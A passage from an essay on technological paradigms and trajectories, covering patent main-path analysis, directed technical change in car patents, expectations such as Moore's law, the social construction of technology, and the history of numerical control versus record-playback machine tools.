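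When Martinelli added the patents up to 1999, a path based on packet switching replaced most of the path from the 1980s. The new path included patents that were already in her data, such as one granted to Johns Hopkins University in 1984. They joined the main path only after enough later patents built on them.

She counted such a change as a new paradigm only when engineers' problems, methods and skills changed too. Using the technical literature, she grouped the seven generations of switches into four paradigms: manual switchboards, electromechanical switches, electronic circuit switching and packet switching. She had enough patents to test only the last change, from circuit to packet switching.

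Packet switching passed her test because the knowledge came from another industry and because it changed the problem engineers were working on. They had been trying to prevent blocked calls, and now they worried about lost packets and which traffic should go first. The path changed again between 1999 and 2003, when engineers replaced a compromise that sent packets along a route fixed in advance with internet-style switches, but she counted that as a new trajectory within the same paradigm.

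Martinelli's boundaries between paradigms are partly a matter of judgement. She records that the first digital switches required skills in digital circuits and Boolean algebra that earlier electronic switches had not, yet she puts both in one paradigm. Someone else could reasonably separate them. She says that the method can detect a break in the path, but that a researcher has to read the patents to identify what kind it is. She read them and checked her account in interviews with engineers who had worked in the industry at the time.

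### How far to trust a main path

For years, the best argument for main path analysis was that the paths looked right to people who knew the field. In *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, Price and Evans (2025) tested the method more strictly on more than twenty networks built from real data and on two kinds of artificial network, in which they could calculate the most direct line from start to finish.

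In the artificial networks, the main path ran close to the most direct line, so the method does find something. But a much simpler rule, taking the path with the most links, gave similar results. Price and Evans report "no advantage in using the traditional main path methods".

Their more damaging finding is that any single path leaves out many documents about as important as the ones on it. They recommend looking at every document on any of the longest paths. In the network of seven patents, all five routes have three links, so this rule keeps all seven patents, including G, and doesn't simplify the network. In their large networks of documents about vaccines, it gave a set that was wider than a single path but still small enough to be useful.

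Park and Magee (2016), in *Tracing technological development trajectories*, had already argued that main paths could miss a field's most important patents. They gave the hypothetical example of a main path for light-emitting diodes that left out the blue diode patents, which nobody who knew the field would accept. Their method starts with the patents whose knowledge seems to persist most in later ones. To measure this, they divide each patent's knowledge equally among the patents it cites. In the small network, half of F's knowledge comes from D and half from E, and half of E's comes from C and half from G. So a quarter of F's knowledge traces back to G and three-quarters to C, through D and E. By this measure G is less important than C, but not negligible.

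Park and Magee then trace links backwards and forwards from the highest-scoring patents. Among 5,203 solar power patents granted or filed between 1976 and 2013, they identify 159 this way, in three connected groups covering solar cells, the panels that hold them and the systems for mounting panels. A single main path through the same patents would have made the field appear to have only one direction.

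The main path algorithm returns a narrow path from any citation network, even an artificial one, so a narrow path is not evidence of the narrow attention among engineers that Dosi's theory describes. Martinelli's path for telephone switches is more informative, because it kept the same course for years and then changed. Its early stability is partly a product of the method, since each calculation includes all the patents from the previous one. The change after 1994 is stronger evidence, because the new patents had to outweigh decades of old ones.

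Price and Evans also mention that a main path that makes sense is easier to publish than one that doesn't, so the number of apparently successful studies exaggerates how well the method works. Citations have problems too, because inventors and lawyers cite earlier patents for legal reasons, and patent examiners add others that the inventor may never have read.

### The options that dropped out

Both methods measure whether other people followed a design, not how good it was. Frenken and Leydesdorff label aircraft "failures" if they differed from earlier designs and few later ones resembled them. This group includes Concorde and the seaplanes. They class the Boeing 747 as having had little influence on later aircraft, although Boeing built it for more than fifty years.

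An option can be dropped for good or bad reasons, and a plot looks the same either way. Airlines had a fair chance to judge Concorde. The British and French governments paid for it and two airlines flew it for 27 years, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that no other airline kept it in service. Flying boats lost much of their advantage when governments built long runways during the Second World War, which had little to do with how well the flying boats were designed.

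In 1990, packet switching was off the main path for telephone switches, and most telephone engineers thought they had sound reasons to prefer what they had. Martinelli's figures for that period contain no sign that packet switching would win. It won because computer engineers, who had different users and different worries, had spent years developing it. Without their work, it might still look like a side branch, and someone studying the patents could not tell it from an option that deserved to be neglected.

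## Do prices, interests or expectations explain the direction of invention better?

Measured technologies often keep to one direction for years, but plots of products and patent citations don't show why. Dosi attributed it to a paradigm that engineers share. Other writers point to prices, to the expectations of the people who invest in a technology, or to the groups who use it and argue over what it is for. Any of these could produce an orderly path even if engineers could see the alternatives.

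### Prices and market size

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes relatively more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. From 1998 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, developed a theory of directed technical change, in which firms invest in whichever line of research is more profitable. Inventions that work with a scarce input can earn a high price, because whatever that input produces is scarce too, while those that work with a plentiful input sell in larger numbers. Acemoglu's first example was the growing number of American college graduates in the 1970s. He argued that this growth enlarged the market for tools that graduates use, and so helped to raise their wages later.

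In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied the theory to clean and dirty technologies that can replace each other. Slightly simplified, their formula for the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

R = (1 + τ)^ε × (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d are the present productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, τ is a tax on the dirty one, α is the share of machines in production costs, and ε measures how readily buyers swap one for the other. Suppose α is one third and ε is 3, so buyers swap fairly easily. If the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one and there is no tax, clean research is about 40% as profitable as dirty research. Firms therefore keep improving the dirty technology, and the gap widens. A 36% tax would make the two equally profitable, and once the clean technology had caught up, firms would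 keep improving it without a tax.

The result reverses if buyers need the two technologies together. When ε is 0.5, research on the weaker technology earns about 26% more, and the gap between the two closes.

In this theory, profit alone can therefore produce something very like a trajectory. The firms in the model know about both technologies and keep to the dirty one because it pays better, whereas Dosi's engineers keep to theirs because it is what they know and think about.

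### Clean and dirty car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty ones. Firms filed about one clean patent for every ten dirty ones in the 1980s and six for every ten by 2005.

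Governments tax fuel differently, so car makers selling in different countries can face different fuel prices in the same year. Aghion and colleagues estimated each firm's exposure to each country's prices from where it had patented before 1986. If a firm had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices got twice the weight of German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. They also added up each firm's past patents, counting older ones for 20% less each year, and the patents of other firms in the countries where its inventors worked. They then followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected everyone in a given year.

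These are their main estimates of the change in new patents that goes with a 10% increase in each factor:

| 10% increase in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3.1% | about 0 |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents nearby | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents nearby | −1.7% | +1.5% |

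Firms responded to fuel prices, as Acemoglu's theory predicts. They also tended to stay with the kind of technology they already had, as Dosi's theory predicts, but Acemoglu's predicts this too, which weakens the support for Dosi's. In the model that Aghion and colleagues use, a firm with better petrol engines has a larger market share, so each further improvement is worth more to it. It would keep working on petrol engines even if its engineers understood batteries perfectly. The estimates are good evidence that a firm's past matters, but they don't show whether it matters through knowledge or through profit.

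The figures also count against a strong version of the exclusion effect. Firms with more past dirty patents later filed slightly more clean ones, and all the leading patent holders except the battery maker Samsung SDI held both kinds. But car makers had known about electric cars since the nineteenth century, whereas the exclusion effect concerns options that nobody proposes, which patents can't measure.

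The effect of fuel prices on clean patents is less certain than the table suggests. With an older statistical method, the estimated increase was 1.9% instead of 9.7%, and so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. Aghion and colleagues distrust that method here because it doesn't properly account for how a firm's earlier patents affect its later ones. But when they started the analysis in 1991 instead of 1986, only their preferred method produced a clear effect on clean patents. The size of the response also varies between studies. For a 10% rise in energy prices, Crabb and Johnson found about 4% more energy-saving patents in the American car industry, while David Popp found about 0.6% more in power generation.

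Aghion and colleagues also used their estimates to project future patenting, which they call a rough exploration. If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents would not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. If prices rose by 40% and stayed there, it would do so in 2020. When they removed the influence of past patents, the gap between clean and dirty was narrower without a price rise, but the same 40% rise also did much less to close it. In their model, accumulated knowledge keeps firms on the old path until a large enough push moves them to a new one, and then keeps them on that.

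### How prices change the direction

Dosi and Nelson accept that prices and demand affect invention, and distinguish several ways in which they can do so.

Prices can redirect search within a paradigm. During the American Civil War, a blockade cut off most of the American cotton that British mills used, so they turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean. The economist Walker Hanlon found that British inventors then patented many more machines for cleaning and preparing it. These were familiar kinds of machine adapted to a different fibre. Industrial conflict can also redirect search in this way.

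Demand can also move effort from one technology to another, as Schmookler found in American inventors' shift from horseshoes to cars and tractors. Dosi and Nelson think the evidence for this is mixed. They cite Christopher Freeman's review, which concluded that most innovations described as demand-led were fairly minor improvements along established trajectories. In the early years of synthetic materials, drugs and dyes, the pattern was the opposite of what Schmookler found.

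Finally, prices can change which inventions firms adopt, even if engineers search exactly as before. Nelson and Winter showed this with a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the present one. Each state is a ratio in which a firm uses two inputs. As in their two-stage model of search, the firm finds techniques at random and keeps the better one, here the one that is cheaper at current prices.

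In an invented example, brickworks use either fuel-heavy techniques, with 60% fuel and 40% labour, or labour-heavy ones, with the proportions reversed. Each year every firm finds one new technique, which is equally likely to be fuel-heavy or labour-heavy. The new technique is equally likely to need 30% less, 10% less, 10% more or 30% more total input than the firm's current one.

When a unit of fuel costs the same as a unit of labour, a firm adopts any technique that needs less input. A fuel-heavy firm therefore has a one in four chance each year of becoming labour-heavy, since half the techniques it finds are labour-heavy and half of those are cheaper. A labour-heavy firm has the same chance of moving the other way. If the price of fuel doubles, 10 units of input cost 16 with a fuel-heavy technique and 14 with a labour-heavy one. A fuel-heavy firm will then accept a labour-heavy technique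 even if it needs 10% more input, because 1.1 × 14 is less than 16. A labour-heavy firm will accept a fuel-heavy technique only if it needs 30% less.

| Price of fuel | Yearly chance of fuel-heavy → labour-heavy | Yearly chance of labour-heavy → fuel-heavy | Long-run share of labour-heavy firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

The industry ends up using much less fuel even though its engineers were looking in the same places as before. An observer might wrongly conclude that they had set out to save fuel. Nelson and Winter proved a more general result of this kind for two inputs, though Dosi and Nelson note that it depends on many formal conditions.

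The car patents probably reflect more than one of these effects. Aghion and colleagues separated out "grey" patents, which cover inventions that make petrol engines use less fuel. For a 10% rise in fuel prices, clean patents rose by about 8% and other engine patents fell by about 8%. Grey patents rose by about 3%, which could be chance. This fits a shift of effort towards clean vehicles, and perhaps some redirection towards fuel-saving within engine work. Selection may also explain some of the change. Patenting in three places costs money, so a firm could make much the same inventions as before but patent more of those that expensive fuel had made valuable.

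Dosi and Nelson add that knowledge limits what prices can do. Given what engineers know today, they find it hard to imagine making extremely pure silicon without a great deal of energy, however expensive energy becomes. They think that over long periods, new paradigms influence the direction of invention more than price changes do. This is the main disagreement with Acemoglu, and it is partly about timescale. A car maker can respond to a fuel tax within a few years because batteries already exist, but a tax on coal in 1900, however high, could not have produced a nuclear reactor.

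### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist MacKenzie argues that Nelson, Winter and Dosi are wrong to see technological trajectories as "natural". He thinks a technology can keep moving in one direction partly because people believe it will and invest accordingly.

Moore's law is the usual example of expectations guiding invention. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He predicted 65,000 components by 1975, and later revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a shared plan, which later became international, setting out what each generation of chips would require and when. Makers of printing machines, chemicals and design software could then start work years before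 anyone needed their products. A chip company that fell behind expected its rivals to keep to the schedule, so it had a strong reason to catch up.

Expectations can determine whether a technology gets developed, even when the physics and prices are the same. Suppose the next printing machine costs 300 to develop, and each of five chip companies would pay the toolmaker 100 more than a machine costs to build. If all five expect the machine to arrive on time, they order it, the toolmaker covers its costs and the machine arrives. If they doubt it, they spend the money on something else, the toolmaker drops the project, and their doubts prove correct.

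Expectations alone do not explain the direction of invention, however. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz and planned its products on that basis. The design never reached 4 gigahertz because the chips became too hot. Intel had been confident that both the number of components on a chip and its speed would keep rising, but only the number of components did.

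Dosi and Nelson could accept much of MacKenzie's argument. They write that, strictly speaking, there is nothing natural about a natural trajectory, and they count engineers' ideas of what is achievable as part of a paradigm. But MacKenzie's account also covers bankers, suppliers and ministers, who can keep a path going or end it without knowing much about the technology. If they lost confidence while the engineers' knowledge stayed the same, MacKenzie would expect the path to break. Dosi's theory gives less reason to expect that, though he did allow for the influence of governments and managers.

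MacKenzie also criticises the economics behind the price explanation. He considers profit maximisation incoherent and calls for "ethnoaccountancy", the study of how people actually calculate the financial value of a technology. Suppose a new engine costs 100 to develop and would bring in 30 a year for ten years. A firm that requires its money back within three years would reject it, because it would recover only 90 in that time. A firm that discounts future income at 10% a year would value the income at about 184 and go ahead. The two firms might therefore respond differently to a fuel tax, even if they agreed about the engineering.

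### Who decides what counts as better

The sociologists of science and technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that people can interpret the same artefact so differently that it is, in effect, more than one thing. They called this interpretative flexibility. Their best-known case is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s partly because it was risky and impressive. Many women and older men considered it dangerous, so a designer couldn't improve the bicycle without deciding whose view of it to accept.

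The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Dunlop introduced it to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists didn't think vibration mattered, and others thought the tyre looked ridiculous. Riders with air-filled tyres began to win races in 1889, and racing cyclists then accepted the tyre as a way of going faster. Pinch and Bijker use "closure" for the point at which the groups involved stop arguing about a design. Here it came when people changed their minds about which problem the tyre solved.

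Dosi placed performance criteria inside the engineers' paradigm, whereas Pinch and Bijker look for them among everyone with a stake in the artefact. Pinch and Bijker's account seems better for the years before closure, because bicycle makers had no agreed list of problems to work on. Dosi's seems better for the following decades, when manufacturers went on refining the small-wheeled bicycle with a chain. The racing results also limit how far interpretation can go, because sceptics could dismiss speed as unimportant but could not plausibly claim that the tyres were slow.

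The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that studies of how groups interpret a technology, like Pinch and Bijker's, tend to include the groups that argued over it and miss the people it affected but nobody consulted.

In 1987 Henk van den Belt and Arie Rip combined the two approaches in a study of synthetic dyes. After William Perkin made the first commercially successful one, mauve, in 1856, manufacturers treated aniline with whatever chemicals seemed promising. From the 1870s chemists had a more systematic method for azo dyes. They treated one compound with nitrous acid and joined the product to a second compound, and very many pairs gave a colour. With 50 compounds of each type, a laboratory had 2,500 possible dyes to try. The method is a good example of a paradigm in Dosi's sense, because it gave chemists a model solution and much routine work to follow.

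But institutions also affected which dyes the chemists looked for. German patent law from 1877 protected a process for making a chemical, not the chemical itself. In 1889 Germany's highest court upheld a patent on Congo red, a dye made by the familiar azo method, because it could colour cotton without a separate fixing agent. Firms could now hope to patent a dye made by a known method if it did something new, so they had good reason to try many combinations. They also tested new dyes on cloth in their own laboratories and rejected most before any customer saw them. Van den Belt and Rip concluded that patents and test laboratories connected the search for new techniques with selection among them, which Dosi had described largely as separate steps.

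Some critics had accused Dosi of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. *Technological Paradigms Revisited* (Peine, 2006) credits van den Belt and Rip with showing that the accusation came largely from Dosi's long discussions of what his idea implied for economics. A trajectory that depends on a court's decision about Congo red does not develop by its own logic.

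### A shared example or shared beliefs

Peine's own criticism concerns the word "paradigm". Kuhn admitted in 1970 that he had used it in more than one sense. It could mean the model achievement that researchers copy, or the whole set of theories, rules and values that a scientific community is committed to. Kuhn considered the first sense more original, because scientists can agree on a model achievement without agreeing on the rules behind it.

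Peine argues that Dosi and the other writers who brought paradigms into the study of technology mentioned exemplary artefacts but concentrated on shared beliefs. His own definition starts from the artefact. Once an industry's producers settle on a dominant design, the specialists who work on it develop a common way of doing research, which leads them to expect certain improvements and look for them.

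The difference matters for evidence because historians can see which design engineers copied, but have to infer what the engineers believed from what they wrote and what they rejected. By Peine's definition, two laboratories that start from the same device but disagree about its users share a design, the first element of a paradigm, but do not yet share a way of working on it.

Peine's definition also covers fewer cases. He limits it to technologies whose producers, rather than users, largely control the design, and whose knowledge is fairly simple and not driven by science. That would exclude drug research, Dosi and Nelson's example of a paradigm without a dominant design. Microelectronics, the technology Dosi knew best, would be a doubtful case. The definition is more precise, but it seems to exclude too much. It is more useful to ask about the shared example and the shared beliefs separately,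 without assuming that evidence of one establishes the other.

Peine applied his version to "smart homes", in which household equipment works together through a network. Companies had discussed the idea since the early 1980s, but in 2006 the field still had no settled products or business models. Peine attributes this partly to the number of established industries involved, each with its own designs and way of doing research. The paradigms that helped engineers make progress within each industry made it harder for the industries to work together.

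### The charge of hindsight

A more basic objection is that people recognise paradigms only afterwards. A historian can say that engineers had a paradigm if they stayed with a technique, and that the paradigm changed if they switched. This is circular if the only evidence for the paradigm is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Peine notes that studying an immature field avoids some of this hindsight bias, because nobody knows yet how the field will turn out, but it is then hard to tell how far the findings apply elsewhere.

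Dosi's theory is easier to test if the analyst describes the paradigm first, using only documents from before the outcome was known. These should identify the problems engineers thought worth solving, the designs they copied and the criteria they used. Several observations would then count against him:

- Engineers in the field disagree about the problems and criteria as much as engineers in unrelated fields do.
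- Designs spread out over time to fill the combinations of features that customers would pay for.
- After a large and lasting price change, established firms move to a quite different body of knowledge within a few years, using the same staff, and do as well as specialists.
- Laboratory records show that engineers regularly proposed and tested very different alternatives, and dropped them because of the results.

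The last of these would count specifically against the exclusion effect, and a field could still have a trajectory without that effect. The car patents are evidence on the third. They show that past patents affected what firms invented next. Finding no effect would have seriously weakened Dosi's account, but directed technical change also predicts the effect, so the finding supports his account only a little.

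Separating the two theories requires a case in which established firms did not consider an alternative that looked profitable at the time and that they could have afforded. Directed technical change predicts that they would have tried it. Such cases are hard to find because profit estimates from the time are rare and often come from people promoting the alternative.

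## Has removing the human operator been a trajectory of its own?

In the late 1940s, American engineers knew two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal to shape. In one, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. In the other, a programmer worked out the movements in an office. By the late 1950s, nearly all the effort was going into the second method. This may therefore be the kind of case that could distinguish Dosi's theory from its rivals, one in which established firms passed over an alternative they could have afforded.

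Mechanisation was one of Nelson and Winter's natural trajectories. Dosi and Nelson describe it as a powerful general trend in production processes that holds across industries and countries, largely regardless of changes in relative prices. They write that machines first replaced human and animal effort, and that more recently information processing has been replacing "human cognition and control".

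A trend this general would belong to no single paradigm. Engineers in spinning and oil refining use different materials and sciences, but they might share one heuristic, which is to find the step that still needs a person and give it to a machine.

Dosi and Nelson's recent evidence comes from *On the sources and significance of interindustry differences in technological opportunities* (Klevorick, Levin and colleagues, 1995), which uses the same survey of American R&D managers that Levin had used to study patents. The paper treats an industry's own past advances as one of three sources of further opportunity, alongside science and advances made elsewhere. Mechanisation can lead to more mechanisation in this way, because mechanising one step often leaves the next manual step as the slowest.

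Managers can report reliably what their laboratories work on, but these managers all worked in one high-wage country at one time, so their answers are weak evidence that prices matter little. Over the past two centuries wages have risen relative to the cost of machines in most industrial countries, so Hicks's theory would predict much the same trend towards mechanisation. To separate the explanations, one would need places where labour became cheaper but engineers kept mechanising.

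Conflict at work is another possible cause. In 1969 Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which strikes had prompted inventions. In the 1820s, Lancashire mill owners whose skilled spinners were on strike asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine maker, for a spinning mule that could run without them, and he patented one in 1825. William Fairbairn built a riveting machine in the 1830s after his boilermakers struck. A strike can explain why an inventor started on a particular machine in a particular year, but it explains less well why mechanisation continued in industries and decades without strikes. Lancashire mills also still employed skilled men to mind the new mules at the end of the century, so the owners did not get all they wanted.

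### Two ways of making the tape

In the 1940s a machinist steered a lathe or milling machine with handles, judging the cut by eye, ear and touch. Car makers could afford machines that made one part millions of times, but most machine tools made small batches of different parts. An automatic machine for this work therefore had to be easy to switch between jobs. Putting the instructions on tape would allow that, and motors developed during the war to aim guns could already move a machine accurately in response to electrical signals. The hard part was getting the right signals onto the tape.

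Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated one solution in 1947. They called it record-playback, a name they took from the inventor Leif Eric de Neergaard. As a machinist made a part, small generators turned the machine's movements into electrical signals, which were recorded on magnetic tape. When the tape was played, motors repeated the movements and cut a part that matched the first to within about a thousandth of an inch. For curved parts, the engineers could record the movements of a tracer, a stylus that follows the outline of a template. They could also erase a mistake and record that stretch of tape again.

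In numerical control, the programmer starts from the drawing. He describes the part mathematically, works out the path of the cutter, and breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Suppose a part has a rounded corner, a quarter of a circle with a radius of 100 millimetres, and the cutter may stray no more than 0.025 millimetres (about a thousandth of an inch) from the true curve. A machine that moves only in straight lines needs 36 of them for that corner, and someone has to calculate where each begins and ends, allowing for the width of the cutter. With record-playback, the tracer would follow a template round the corner in one sweep.

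The historian David Noble, who wrote the standard account of the episode, compared numerical control to the punched cards of a Jacquard loom, which specify the pattern thread by thread, and record-playback to the reproducing pianos of the 1920s, which captured a particular pianist's touch. Both methods were meant to save skilled labour. Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, presented record-playback as a way to copy the work of a few outstanding machinists so that cheaper workers could run the other machines. The drive to mechanise therefore cannot by itself explain why one method won.

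### Who paid, and what they asked for

The Air Force paid for numerical control from the start. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, was using a computer to calculate points along a curve when he thought of using it to position the cutting machine too. The Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, when new fighters needed wing panels that were very hard to machine. He hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at MIT, which demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

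The military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959, according to Noble's *Social choice in machine design* (1979). Few companies wanted it at first, and by 1953 only Giddings and Lewis, a Wisconsin machine-tool maker, had invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force changed the specification for the machine tools it was stockpiling from tracer control to numerical control. It also paid for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, and for maintaining them and learning to use them. Machine-tool makers spent eight times as much on research and development in 1957 as in 1951.

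Here the Air Force financed one technique and then specified it in its orders, whereas military buyers of early integrated circuits had mostly paid high prices to whoever had a part that worked.

The Air Force also set the performance criteria. Aircraft parts called for five-axis machining, in which the cutter or the part can tilt in two directions as well as move in three. Noble found that cost to the user, normally an important measure of a machine, counted for little because contractors could pass their costs to the government. Makers competed to meet the specifications and had little reason to design a cheaper machine for ordinary shops.

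The same thing happened with programming. In 1956 Douglas Ross of MIT began work on APT, a language that let a programmer describe a part and have the computer calculate the cutter's path. The Air Force liked it because it could handle five axes and would let contractors exchange programs. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited their own work, but their managers imposed APT for the sake of military contracts. It needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Noble thinks its adoption held back simpler languages for a decade and put numerical control out of reach of many smaller firms, which made up 83% of the metalworking industry in 1971.

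### Managers and machinists

Noble argues more broadly that managers preferred numerical control because it promised them authority over the shop floor. Machinists often worked under piece rates, and they held output down because they expected managers to cut the rate if they produced too much. Managers could do little about this while only machinists knew how fast a job could safely go.

For *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) interviewed engineers who had worked on record-playback and numerical control at General Electric. Earl Troup recalled that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, the number of cuts and output, whereas numerical control gave these decisions to management. John Dutcher had designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel, whose managers complained that operators would finish only eight rolls a day, whatever happened.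 Dutcher said that record-playback could not have solved that problem. One visitor to a demonstration made the same objection, asking for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do".

The setting makes this plausible. The machinists' union at Schenectady won a long and bitter strike in 1946, and disputes over piece rates and faster cutting tools continued for years. In the 1970s Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators could not write the simpler programs. They said operators would not understand the programming language. When Noble pointed out that operators already read the tapes to see what was coming, one manager admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

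Noble's account calls for caution, partly because the engineers were recalling events from about thirty years earlier and the Air Force had destroyed many of its records before he began. He wrote in 1979 that he stressed managers' wish for control because other accounts usually left it out. That omission is a reason to mention the motive, but it doesn't establish that control was the main cause. The Society for the History of Technology describes the book's reception as "distinctly polarized".

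### What record-playback could not do

Record-playback had technical faults. A tape could reproduce only what a machinist or a tracer could already do, and nobody could steer a cutter through five axes at once by hand. The motors made small errors while following the template and again while playing back the tape. Recording also tied up a production machine. Holmes wanted to record slowly and play back fast, but had not finished the device for doing so when customers came to see the machine. They saw a prototype with some 200 electronic tubes, and many doubted that it would survive in a workshop.

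Noble accepts much of this. In 1979 he wrote that record-playback could not meet the Air Force's requirements for four and five axes. He answers that over 90% of metalworking jobs were within a machinist's abilities, so the limits mattered mainly to the Air Force. He also describes efforts to overcome some of the faults. In 1958 the Micro Positioner Corporation had a system that played back four times as fast as it recorded, and a small table on which an operator could make the recording away from the production machine.

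One order complicates both positions. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a five-axis machine to cut aircraft skins, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a design that used tracers and record-playback. So a firm with a reputation to protect thought that record-playback, helped by templates, could do some of the Air Force's most demanding work. But within two years it had decided to calculate the tapes by computer instead. The system it demonstrated in 1955 used General Electric's playback controls to run tapes that no machinist had recorded. The machinery of the two methods was similar enough to combine, and the company kept the playback controls but dropped the machinist who made the first part.

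### What happened to the machinists

In Noble's account of the shop floor, numerical control still needed skilled workers, though many readers took from him that it deprived machinists of their skill. Drills wandered, castings sprang out of shape when released from the clamp, and programs contained mistakes. Managers who put unskilled workers on the expensive new machines soon learned to replace or upgrade those workers.

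Operators also got back some control over speed. The machines had a dial that let operators run the cutter faster or slower than the tape specified, and in some shops Noble found every dial set at 70% or 80%. Some managers responded by writing programs at 130% of the intended speed, so that a dial set at 70% gave 91% of it. Other managers locked the dials, but then parts came out wrong because nobody could correct the cut.

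Critics thought Noble had still made too much of deskilling. James Fallows, reviewing *Forces of Production*, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. B. Kuttner, who knew the trade and had a commercial interest in it as president of Computer Tool and Die Systems in Michigan, took up the question with Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that large aerospace companies, where programming and cutting were separate jobs, had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that most were in small job shops, where he saw the opposite of deskilling.

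Researchers argued about the case for so long that Adler and Borys's *Automation and Skill* (1989) could review three generations of studies of it. Adler's earlier *Automation and skill* (1987) surveyed research on new technologies in general and found that the most recent work in several countries favoured upgrading. Effective automation seemed to enhance skills and require broader responsibility. That finding leaves out the factories that automated badly, where workers may have lost most.

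Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, takes a longer view and finds substantial deskilling among production workers since the 1950s, which comparisons of office staff with factory staff had concealed. Kunst says that automation reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen. This result covers manufacturing as a whole, so it doesn't show what numerical control did. It is also compatible with Adler's finding, because a factory might need fewer machinists than before while those who remained needed to know more.

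### Programming at the machine

Most developers of both methods expected that once the tape existed, someone would only load and unload the machine, not supervise the cutting. The methods differed mainly in who wrote the program. In the 1970s, cheap computers became small enough to fit inside the controls of numerically controlled machines, which let operators correct programs on the spot.

Noble compared two factories that used the same types of these machines for similar work in the late 1970s and had roughly the same number of employees. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit programs and often kept the controls locked. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmers were present, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At the state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited programs. They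 changed the order of cuts, added or removed operations, and pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the library.

Kongsberg had trained all its operators in programming, and most of its programmers had started as operators. A union shop steward examined new computer systems before managers installed them. Programmers still did most of the work on very complex aircraft parts, the jobs for which the Air Force had wanted numerical control. Noble says the arrangement was unusual even in Norway, and he knew of it partly through people involved in the union's project, who wanted it to succeed. Two factories can show that the technology permitted both arrangements, but not how often either would work well.

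Later controls made programming at the machine much easier. In 1981 the Japanese company Mazak introduced one that let an operator type in a part's dimensions, from which the computer calculated the cutter's path. Recording a worker's movements also continued in robotics, where Noble describes it as the normal way to program robots until shortly before he wrote. A painter could guide a robot's arm through spraying a wheelbarrow, and the robot would repeat the motion.

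### How much did engineers fail to see?

At least five inventors or companies in North America worked on record-playback in the 1940s and 1950s, and General Electric showed it to machine-tool makers, aircraft companies and the Air Force. Most of those who saw it rejected it, sometimes for poor reasons. This history conflicts with a strict reading of the exclusion effect, under which engineers would never have thought of record-playback.

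The case also doesn't clearly meet the stricter test, which requires that the alternative looked profitable. General Electric could have afforded to continue, but it had spent heavily on record-playback and sold only one system, while the government was about to guarantee sales of numerical control. Directed technical change would predict the same choice. The British record also suggests that demand for any kind of automatic control was thin without a military buyer. Hamilton's (1997) thesis on British control technology describes four mid-1950s projects, all abandoned when the expected market failed to appear. Erik Christenson's 1968 survey of automatic machines in Britain for the Trades Union Congress found only six that used record-playback. Air Force orders can't easily explain why British firms bought so few, though American fashions may have influenced them.

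A shared outlook did affect how people judged the options. The best evidence comes from John Diebold, a management consultant who wrote one of the first books on automation. He called record-playback "no small achievement" because it could bring automatic machining to small workshops, where nobody had expected it. Yet he thought that copying hand movements was not the most fruitful use of the new controls, and he looked forward to entirely new kinds of machines. He had no contracts to win or machinists to discipline, so those motives cannot explain why he ranked a working method below a more complete automation that did not yet exist.

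MIT preferred digital computing. In 1951 Thomas Edwards, the Air Force specialist monitoring the project, argued that recorded motion would be much cheaper for machine tools because it needed no high-speed computer. He complained that MIT was not comparing the methods objectively. The laboratory's project director answered that nobody had yet properly studied the difficulties of preparing numerical tapes, and arranged a study. MIT treated the weakness of its own method as a problem to solve, but treated the weaknesses of record-playback as reasons to drop it. A small difference in patience like this can decide which technique accumulates improvements.

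The strongest sign of exclusion came from people who never took part in these meetings. General Electric sold its controls to machine-tool makers, not to the workshops that would use them, so the small firms Diebold had in mind never compared the two methods. Palmer believed users would have wanted record-playback but never knew about it. General Electric's popular tape controls could still record through the 1950s, but the company soon deleted the recording instructions from the manual. In 1968 the inventor Albert Thomas, who had designed his own cheap way of making tapes, complained that a history of automatic control in the trade journal *American Machinist* had left him out. An editor replied sympathetically that "our readers don't have to know about that part of it".

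## Has AI research narrowed in the way a paradigm predicts?

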